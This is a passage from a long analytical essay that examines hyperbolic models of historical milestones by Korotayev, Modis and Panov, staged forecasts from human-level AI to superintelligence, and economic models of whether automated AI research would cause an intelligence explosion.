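Korotayev did this in the 2018 article that also discusses von Foerster's population formula. He started with the Milky Way, as Kurzweil had, which left 27 milestones. He then turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length in years, and searched for the end date that gave the closest fit. The result was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year and the rate is in milestones per year. On R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, it scored 0.999. The curve is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's. In 1829, with 200 years to go, it gives about one milestone per century, and in AD 29 about one per thousand years. Two billion years ago it gives about one per billion years.

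Korotayev criticised Kurzweil for calling this pattern exponential, since an exponential curve has no end date. The disagreement is partly about what the horizontal axis measures. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the rate of milestones doubles with each one, so it grows exponentially when plotted against the milestone's number but hyperbolically when plotted against calendar time.

The physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list in Moscow without knowing of Modis's. It has 19 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution, which he dated to 1950. The others include the rise of the mammals, the first cities, the age of Buddha and Socrates, and the beginning of the Middle Ages. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) assumed that each phase was shorter than the last by a constant factor. The best-fitting factor was 2.67,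 and the phases shrank to zero length in 2004, give or take 15 years. Korotayev applied his own method to an earlier version of the list, with slightly different dates, and got 2027. The fit was again above 0.999.

At the end of 2026, two years remain until the start of 2029, so the rate is 2.054 divided by 2, or about one change as great as the industrial revolution every year. Applied forward from the internet in 1995, the formula predicts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and August 2026, with another before the end of 2027.

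### Why Korotayev expects a slowdown

Korotayev doesn't expect any of this to happen. His main reason is that the formula for milestones has the same hyperbolic shape as the formula for world population, and the population formula stopped working in the early 1970s. He thinks the two are connected, and cites calculations by Alexey Fomin. In the human part of Panov's list, world population grew about 2.8-fold between one revolution and the next, and each gap was shorter than the last by a similar factor. The rate of revolutions therefore rose in proportion to the number of people, as one would expect if more people produce more inventions. When population growth stopped following its formula, the milestones should have done the same. Korotayev concludes that the dates 2027 and 2029 mark the end of the old pattern of acceleration, and that the slowdown began some decades earlier.

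The argument is reasonable for the last few thousand years but supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If the rate of milestones is proportional to population, dividing one formula by the other gives one milestone a year for every 114 billion people. With a little over 8 billion people, that is one about every 14 years, which is far slower than one a year but faster than at any time in the past. The rate would fall only if population fell. The link to population is therefore a reason to expect acceleration to stop, but a slowdown would need some further cause. If machines did much of the inventing, the rate would no longer be proportional to population.

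David LePoire, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, suggests causes such as costlier energy and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines the two kinds of curve in one equation:

y′ = k[y(1 − y)]²

Here y is the share of all possible progress that has already taken place, y′ is its speed, and k is a constant. While y is small, 1 − y is close to 1, and growth is nearly hyperbolic. Progress is fastest when y reaches one half, then slows down as gradually as it sped up. The equation shows that past hyperbolic growth is compatible with a gradual slowdown later. It doesn't help locate the halfway point, because using it requires assuming a ceiling on progress.

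### Modis's two forecasts

Modis himself tried both an exponential and a logistic curve. Since his complexity scores are rates, he could extend each curve to the next milestone, read off a score, and turn it back into a number of years. Modis (2022), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, gives these dates:

| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
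| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

On the exponential curve, a new milestone should have been arriving every six days by 2022, with infinite change less than a year later. On the logistic curve, the wait between milestones grows from 38 years to 245.

Both come from the same 27 scores, and both fit them about equally well. In the logistic version, the total complexity follows an S-curve, so the amount added by each milestone rises and falls in the shape of a bell. For milestone number n, the amount is

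Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(n − n₀))) (1 + e^(α(n − n₀)))]

where M is the eventual total, α sets the steepness and n₀ is the peak. Long before the peak, the second bracket is almost exactly 1 and the first is dominated by its exponential term. The formula then reduces to Mαe^(α(n − n₀)), which is an ordinary exponential. Modis's peak is at about the 28th milestone, and his forecasts imply an α of about 0.8. With those values, the bell and its own early exponential differ by less than 4% until the 23rd milestone, the fall of Rome. After that they separate quickly, and beyond the peak one falls while the other keeps rising.

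The choice between the two forecasts therefore depends almost entirely on the last four gaps between milestones, out of fifteen billion years of history. These gaps lasted 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. The second and third were each about 40% as long as the one before, but the fourth was nearly as long as the third, which is most of the evidence for a peak. The fourth gap runs from 1950 to 1995, the year Modis chose for the internet. If he had chosen 1969, when the internet's predecessor ARPANET started, the gap would have been 19 years and the gaps would have kept shrinking at about the same rate. Modis's rule is to date a milestone from when society began to feel its effects, which rules out the 1969 date, but it seems unlikely that he applied the same rule to the wheel.

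Modis also has a theoretical argument for the bell-shaped curve. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the mixture is simple to describe at first, complicated while the cream is swirling, and simple again once it has spread evenly. He thinks civilisation is now at the swirling stage. But this physics applies to a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun, and Modis concedes that the milestones describe an open system. Even if complexity must eventually decline, the analogy gives no reason to expect the decline to begin this century.

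His other evidence was that the exponential curve predicted five milestones by 2021, and he had seen none. This is a better argument than the one about the coffee cup, though it depends on his own judgement of what counts as a milestone.

### Why such a list always yields a date

The most serious objection is that the formula describes how people make lists. Suppose a milestone happened x years before some end date, and the next one happened x/q years before it, where q is a fixed number greater than 1. The gap between them is

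x − x/q = x(q − 1)/q

and the rate, which is one divided by the gap, is

[q/(q − 1)] / x

This is Korotayev's formula, with q/(q − 1) in place of 2.054. The corresponding q is about 1.95, so each milestone is roughly half as far from 2029 as the one before. The hyperbola only restates this spacing. Anyone who picks events at roughly 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago will get a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the year of writing. If they leave out the most recent decades because their importance is still unclear, the date will move slightly into the future.

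People do tend to pick events this way. They know more about recent centuries and divide them more finely. In Modis's list, the first land plants, the first trees and the first reptiles share one entry, while the transistor and the internet have separate ones. Someone told Modis that Facebook should be on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years, and conceded that fading memory alone could explain the pattern.

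The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because the dates range from ten billion years ago to a few decades ago, and almost any list that thins out into the past will fit well over such a range. Scattering 27 dates at random along a logarithmic scale of that length would typically give an R² of around 0.96. Modis similarly criticized Kurzweil for relying on high correlations, which a poor fit can also produce. Korotayev's R² of 0.999 does mean that the spacing is more even than chance would produce, but the number that should be 2.054 varies between about 1.3 and 3 for individual gaps. Modis's histogram also made the spacing more even. Its intervals widen roughly in proportion to age, and events that are close together on that scale merge into one milestone, which removes the very short gaps that a random list would contain.

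LePoire's own list shows how easily dates can fit a pattern. It has transitions at 5 billion, 1.5 billion, 500 million, 150 million and 50 million years ago, and continues in the same way down to 500, 150 and 50 years ago. It places speech at 1.5 million years ago and farming at 15,000. LePoire offers the list only as a possible way to organise the past, and the dates are clearly rounded. But the lists in this literature give speech three different dates, between 300,000 and 2.2 million years ago.

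The objection shows that a date calculated from such a list depends heavily on when the compiler was writing. It doesn't disprove the acceleration itself, since single-celled life lasted for billions of years with few visible changes, and more has been invented since 1800 than in the previous two thousand years.

### How independent the two lists are

Korotayev replies that he too had many complaints about the choice of milestones and their dates, and that he began to take the lists seriously only when he found that two of them gave nearly the same formula. Modis used only Western works in English, Panov used mostly Russian ones, and they had no source in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. If the pattern came from one person's habits, someone using different sources should have found a different pattern.

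But the two men could share a bias without using the same sources. Both were writing in the early 2000s, and a tendency to notice recent events would affect them equally. Panov's choices were also less independent of the conclusion than his sources suggest. He admits that there is "no exact method to select biospheric revolutions". For human history he followed the periods of Igor Diakonov and Sergei Kapitza, who had both already argued that history was accelerating. Diakonov had also written that a singularity of history must lie in the near future.

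The agreement on the end date is weaker evidence still, because the lists differ most in their early entries, which have almost no effect on that date. Moving the end date by 20 years changes the interval between it and an event two thousand years ago by 1%, and the interval from the Cambrian explosion by practically nothing, but it changes the interval from 1950 by about a quarter. The last few entries therefore determine the date, and Modis and Panov largely agree on these. Both have milestones at the time of the first printed books, for steam power, and in 1950. Modis's next event is the internet in 1995, while Panov used the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991 to measure the last gap. The gaps of 45 and 41 years are almost the same, though the events that end them have little to do with each other.

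The choice of method matters as much as the choice of list. Panov's calculation gave 2004 and Korotayev's gave 2027 for nearly the same events, so the two-year difference between 2027 and 2029 can't show how accurate either date is. Korotayev says in a note that such a close match must be largely a coincidence. He also mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a singularity from human history in two ways. One gave 1921, twelve years after he was writing, which fits the objection, but the other gave 2025, which doesn't. With so few old examples, the history of these calculations can't settle the matter either.

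### Whether AI is the next milestone

Modis has changed his mind about whether a milestone has occurred since 1995. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate. He later suggested that achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might together qualify in about 2033. He now counts AI as a milestone in its own right and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than his exponential one. If AI is the only milestone since the internet, the exponential forecast has still failed, because it required five by 2021. But the gap before AI is 28 years, much shorter than the previous one, so the gaps, which had apparently stopped shrinking in 1995, are shrinking again.

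Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how AI got onto the list. He reduced the set to 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and rebuilt it from 128 events. An event counts as "major" if it appears at least twice in the data. Three of the four main sources came from his original 2002 study, so they could not have included an event of 2023. The fourth was a list of 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which Modis checked and edited, and a few scientists each suggested one or two additions. Requiring two mentions is at least a rule, but it measures only how often an event appears in sources Modis chose.

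Modis has also changed his ranking of AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (Modis, 2023), AI adds somewhat less complexity than the internet. Two years later its importance was comparable, and in the 2026 article its impact is greater. The ranking changed because the fitted curve shifted slightly, and that curve does not measure what AI can do. A milestone's score depends only on the wait for the next one. The internet's wait was 28 years, so AI will outrank it if the next milestone comes before 2051. The 2023 paper forecast that milestone for 2052, and the 2026 article forecasts it for about 2050.

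Panov's categories would probably lead to a different answer. His last revolution is the shift of most workers in industrial countries into services and information, and AI could easily count as a later stage of it. A defender of Korotayev's formula could instead fill every place it leaves open: gene editing and deep learning in 2012, the messenger-RNA vaccines in 2020, chatbots in 2023 or 2024, and AI agents in 2026. Few people would rank all of these with the industrial revolution, so on any ordinary reading the formula has already failed. But neither Modis nor Panov gives a test that would include AI and exclude gene editing. Korotayev and LePoire acknowledge in *The Singularity in Big History* that contributors to their own book on the subject still disagree about whether the milestones point to a singularity, an S-curve or no pattern.

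## The steps from human-level machines to superintelligence

Modis and Panov chose their milestones in hindsight, but people who forecast stages of machine intelligence have to describe each stage before it arrives, so that others can later check whether it did. Most of these sequences run from a machine about as capable as a person to one far more capable than its builders. They differ a good deal in where they place those two points and what they put between them.

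### Solomonoff's seven milestones

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) contains one of the earliest sequences. It has seven milestones, and all but the first were then in the future. Solomonoff mostly gave intervals rather than dates, so the last column below adds them up from 1985, taking "a few years" as three.

| Milestone | Description | Timing | Implied years |
|---|---|---|---|
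| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting that launched modern AI research | 1956 | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problems | Probably 2 to 25 years away | 1987–2010 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
| D | A computer that can read almost any English text and use what it learns | 5 to 10 years after B | 1992–2020 |
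| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person in the fields it was built for | A few years after C and D | 1995–2023 |
| F | Machines with the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E | 2005–2033 |
| G | Machines with many times that capacity | About 11 years after F | 2016–2044 |

Solomonoff thought Milestone B could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, which would widen the range for Milestone G to 2015–2069. He called B the most critical bottleneck and complained that commercial work was drawing bright students away from theory.

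The milestones have not come in this order. Language models can read almost any English text and use the information in it, which meets milestone D. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for years, which meets E, at least in mathematics. But the developers of these systems did not start from a general theory of problem solving. The closest thing to such a theory is AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that performs as well as possible on average across all computable tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that no computer can run AIXI, but Solomonoff wanted a theory with practical methods for real machines.

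### Solomonoff's equations

The step from F to G comes from a small mathematical model. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start, and let t be the time in years. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers. The first equation is

dc/dt = Rx

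It means that the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. The second is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. The constant of proportionality, A, is based on past experience. Computing power per dollar doubled about every four years when only humans were doing the research, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733.

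To combine the two equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx and divide it by the first. The x cancels, leaving dx/dc = Ac/R. Integrating from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

and putting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, the c² term dominates, and growth is hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model of population.

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that c would reach infinity after 4.62 years in that case, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Direct integration gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so his figures are each about a tenth of a year too high, which makes no practical difference. Spending a hundredth as much delays the infinity by only about 17 years, because falling prices eventually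 make up for a small budget.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and said that a hundredfold increase was enough for Milestone G. With R at 0.1, the community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8 years, and reaches a hundred times after 10.9 years. The first doubling therefore takes nearly half the period, while the increase from ten to a hundred times the original size takes about a year.

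He chose 0.1 for R on the basis of hardware costs. In 1985 he guessed that a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost $10 million. If the price halved every four years, it would be about $10,000 in 2025. He took the size of the community to be 10,000 such machines, which would then cost $100 million. At a budget of $10 million a year, the infinity would come in 2036. In an afterthought he said that his price might be 3 to 10 times too low, but that he had probably overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can.

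The model assumes that a machine researcher is worth as much as a human one, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing gets cheaper, however hard the remaining problems become. It also assumes that a better chip design lowers prices immediately, without waiting for a factory. Solomonoff himself thought the critical assumption was that computing costs could keep falling exponentially, which had so far required a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. The model's constant budget was too cautious, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade.

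### Chalmers's three premises

Solomonoff's machines become cheaper and more numerous, but the equations don't require any of them to be more intelligent than a person. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which computer designers run on the computers they design and so think faster, but no better, with each generation. If speed doubles for every two years of working time as the designers experience it, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the whole series is over in four years.

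His own argument is about intelligence and uses three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
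3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The premises imply that there will be superintelligence. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if nothing stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. The obstacles Chalmers considers are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He thinks the most likely obstacle is a decision by people or machines not to go ahead.

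For the first premise, Chalmers points out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. The main objection he does not rule out is that a nonphysical part of the mind might affect the brain in a way no simulation could copy. He has some sympathy for dualism but sees little evidence for this version of it. The objection matters less now than in 2010, because the AI systems of 2026 did not come from simulating brains. Chalmers thought in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

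The second premise depends on people first reaching human level by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can refine the process to get a genius every time. Brain simulation has a similar limit, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still only that brain. Machine learning looks more promising because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. The available methods might still happen to stop improving at human level. That seems an unlikely coincidence in general, but it is a particular concern for language models, because they learn mostly from human writing and the supply of good text is limited. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this by having systems learn from the results of their own actions, in simulations and in the real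 world. Go programs became better than any human player largely by playing against themselves, but Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, unlike most intellectual work.

The third premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers. Chalmers then needs a "proportionality thesis" that a given percentage gain in intelligence always brings at least the same percentage gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If that holds, the next machine can be at least 10% more intelligent again, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the original designers.

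Chalmers regards such diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In reply, he suggests that small differences in ability can have large effects on design, since Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important. The example is weak because it compares two people at one time, with all the earlier mathematics available to Turing, and gives little evidence of how hard the next design becomes after each success. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects Chalmers's defence and calls the growth assumptions behind the argument scientifically implausible. Chalmers had earlier responded to 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), where he expressed mild disappointment that none focused on the proportionality thesis.

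The thesis also depends on what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will fail on some other scale, which can be constructed by, for instance, taking logarithms. The scale therefore has to reflect differences in ability that people care about.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has five stages. It defines the early stages by jobs in an AI company rather than on a general scale. The last column of the table below gives the speed-ups from an older forecast, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which uses slightly different stages.

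| Stage | What the AI can do | Speed-up in the older forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Do all of an AI company's coding | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Match the best human researcher, making all human researchers unnecessary | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | 250 times |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | no figure |
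| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks | 2,000 times |

The current model measures "twice as much" in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, as expected in a group of about 700, the superintelligent researcher is six above the best researcher and nine above the median. If ability followed a normal distribution, about one person in 10¹⁹ would be that good.

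The speed-ups apply to software research, with computing power held fixed. A speed-up of 5 means that a company with AI can do in one week what would take five weeks without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would be about 100 times as fast at the first stage. The overall speed-up is much lower because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to run. If nothing else changed, coding 100 times as fast would make the whole process five times as fast only if coding had taken up about 80% of research time. They also expected gains from reorganising the work, since companies with almost free coding could concentrate their computing power on the most promising projects.

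They then estimated how long people would need to get from each stage to the next without AI. Their median estimates were 4 years from coder to researcher, 19 more to the superintelligent researcher, and another 95 to superintelligence. With AI's help, they estimated that these 118 years would shrink to about 13 months. But their 80% range for the last step ran from 2.4 to a million years of human work. The higher speed-ups are just as hard to support with evidence. In the scenario for a 2,500-fold speed-up in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI chooses experiments ten times better and learns five times as much from each. That gives a factor of 50, so everything else, including avoiding bugs and running smaller experiments, would have to provide another factor of 50.

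The current model calculates the speed-up from its other assumptions instead of assigning one to each stage. In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought that coding at the first stage, the Automated Coder, would be 20 times as fast as without AI. The full model's median was 32 times. These figures cover only coding, so they aren't comparable with the older figure of 5 times, which covered the whole research process.

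Kokotajlo put the coding speed-up in mid-2026 at 2 times. To project it forward, he subtracts 1, because a speed-up of 1 means no help, and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. To reach the Automated Coder, the remainder has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, until the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times, while METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, found at most 1.2 times in a study and warned that this figure was probably too low. Starting from 4 times, the calculation gives 13 months, and from 1.2 times it gives 33.

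A reader's comment under the update raises a more basic problem. A tool can make programmers 20 times as fast and still produce nothing without them, so a high speed-up doesn't prove that a company could dismiss its programmers, as the milestone requires. The group's other main method projects the length of coding task that AI can complete, but METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing a single uncertain number in that projection could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

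### Google DeepMind's continuum

The Google DeepMind report has only two main milestones, and it defines neither sharply. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a machine that performs at the level of the median person on most intellectual tasks. Their superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts are restricted to the technology of 2010, because without some such limit they could in principle build a superintelligence themselves and use it to win.

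This is a much higher standard than the AI Futures Project's, which compares an AI with individual professionals. Two forecasters who agree about every future machine could therefore give different dates for superintelligence. Definitions of human level vary just as much. Chalmers and the DeepMind report both set it near the middle of the population, while the AI Futures Project has no stage for the average person.

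Genewein and colleagues assume a continuous scale of intelligence between and beyond these two points. In principle, they measure intelligence by average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score, and real machines can only approach it. A system that performed at expert level on a broad set of tasks would be between AGI and ASI, and they see no need to name it.

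One report describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. Developers could scale up existing methods, discover a new kind of AI, or combine many systems into organisations that are more capable than any member. AI could also do the research that improves AI. The first and third routes don't require any single machine to be more intelligent than a person, since a superintelligence may be a collective of millions of copies. The report estimates that each year, hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same result to a third. Together, these multiply the effective supply of computing by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that pace would provide enough computing to run ten billion copies for every copy running today, which is more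 than one per living person.

Copies also have advantages that a group of people lacks. They can share everything they have learned, take in several books in seconds, and pause or restart without loss. Adding a machine that reasons as well as an average person would therefore have a different effect from adding another average person. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues doubt that progress will stop near the human level. They also suggest that a series of transformations, as AI brings advances in one field after another, may be more likely than the single great change people often expect when AGI arrives. They don't claim to know how fast this would happen, and they list frictions that could slow or halt every route.

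### Research goals for 2026 and 2028

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI's internal goals were to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he means a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model might train its successor from start to finish, probably a small one first.

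Clark's evidence comes mainly from tests of skills that AI research requires.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in real software | about 2% (late 2023) | 93.9% (2026) |
| Reproducing a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| Machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Speeding up a small training program | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

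For the last test, a human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. AI also became able to complete longer tasks. In 2022 it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a human about 30 seconds, and in 2026 it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take about 12 hours.

A computer can score the results of all these tasks, and someone else has already decided that they are worth doing. In a harder test, closer to the actual work of an AI company, AI agents had to train small language models further to do well on a range of benchmarks. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, while versions that professional researchers had trained scored 51%. Clark concludes that AI can automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that nobody yet knows how much of the research it can do. He doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet,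 but he argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from enlarging a system, finding what breaks and fixing it.

The goal of an AI intern has been met, in the ordinary sense of the word. An intern carries out tasks that someone else has chosen and has a supervisor check the work, and AI systems were doing this at the leading companies well before September 2026. The goal for 2028 requires much more. As of mid-2026, the AI Futures Project estimated a coding speed-up of 2 times, short of the 20 times that even its first stage requires. Axios also found that people still set the goals and check the results, so a full automated researcher does not yet exist.

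### Whether the human level is special

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that the human level has no special place in these sequences. He places human intelligence at one point in a wide range that also includes cockroaches and mice, and sees no reason to suppose that passing it sets off rapid growth. A common reply is that people are the only creatures that can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes the conclusion, because people may not be clever enough to build a machine that can start an intelligence explosion, and a machine that surpasses them may not be clever enough either.

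The first half of that answer has become weaker, since people have built machines that do useful AI research, but the second half still stands. A machine as good as today's researchers could presumably continue their progress, but whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Chalmers agrees with Walsh about the starting point. He says a machine far below human level overall could begin the process if it had the right ability to improve itself, though he knew of no clear example.

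Others object that there is no single scale on which a machine could pass the human level. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, but this need not be true of machines. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require general intelligence. It requires an ability, which he calls G, that makes a system better at creating systems with G in proportion to how much of it the system has. Programming might be one. It also requires another ability that people care about, H, which increases when G becomes large enough. If both conditions hold, G explodes and H rises with it. H might be scientific reasoning, but Chalmers thinks wisdom and happiness are less likely to increase with G.

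The obvious choice for G is the ability to do AI research, and the AI Futures Project builds its early stages around it. This threshold is well above the ability of the average person, who can't do AI research. Machines could still reach it before they reach AGI as the DeepMind report defines it, if they remain poor at other things.

The models of 2026 do not fit easily into any sequence that begins with a human-level machine. They are far above the average person in mathematics and programming, but well below good professionals in some of the creative tasks Marcus listed. Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++ were supposed to arrive one after another, but in mathematics a machine has already passed the first level and is competing with the best people, before reaching that level in other fields. Genewein and colleagues accept that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many things, so it will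 not much resemble a person of average ability.

Choosing AI research as the threshold reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because AI research also requires a mixture of skills. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Research therefore speeds up somewhat long before machines can replace researchers, but most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent of the work. The speedup thus depends on the machine's weakest skill rather than its average. If some of the remaining time is spent waiting for experiments, better skills alone won't eliminate that wait.

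A machine may also need many skills to replace AI researchers. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critic was startled that one participant thought a superhuman AI researcher had to beat people at "basically everything except vision". The reply was that this stage covers everything people in an AI company do to make AI better at AI research. That probably includes judging unclear results, planning months of work and coordinating with others. On this reading, a machine that could fully replace AI researchers would be close to human level in most other intellectual work. Walsh's distinction between the human level and some other tipping point would then matter less in practice.

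The skill in which machines are weakest can change quickly. Forecasters have often expected it to be research taste, the judgement of which experiments to run and what to learn from them. But according to the AI Futures Project, the model Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research in 2026, on tasks where the right answer could be checked. Most decisions about research directions cannot be checked for months or years. If AI research improves machines fastest where checking is easy, they could become superintelligent in mathematics well before they are superintelligent in general.

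## Whether better AI would quickly build still better AI

Suppose machines could do all the research at an AI company. Part of their work would be to make AI software do the same tasks with less computing power. Each success would let the company run more machine researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would look for the next improvement. This is the simplest form of recursive self-improvement. AI progress would probably speed up as soon as the machines took over the research, because there would be so many of them. An intelligence explosion would also require each round of improvement to take less time than the one before.

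*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the first machine workforce might be. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day, and an AI agent produces about half a million in a research test lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used in one test gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert machine would cost no more to run than today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that it might cost far more. If the first such machines needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

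### More researchers against harder problems

Eth and Davidson explain the two possible outcomes with an invented example. One machine writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two machines. The outcome then depends on how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Doubling | Machines at work | Papers, if the number triples | Months | Papers, if it rises by half | Months |
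|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder whether the number of papers needed for each doubling triples every time or rises by only half. If it triples, the work grows faster than the workforce and progress slows. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the whole infinite series would be over in eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential.

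The same idea can be put as an equation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and E the research effort that goes into it. Then

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures what a company gains by adding researchers. If it is below 1, doubling the staff less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

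Progress therefore speeds up only if λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last, and if it is −0.2, each takes about 15% longer. If the first doubling takes six months, A reaches infinity in a little under four years in the first case, while in the second the tenth doubling alone takes 21 months. Solomonoff's model is the special case where λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

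Researchers usually work with the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. This ratio has to be above 1. It is useful because people can estimate it before any machine researcher exists. While progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

### Estimates of r

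Eth and Davidson relied on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures are above 1, but only the one for image recognition comes from a field close to modern AI.

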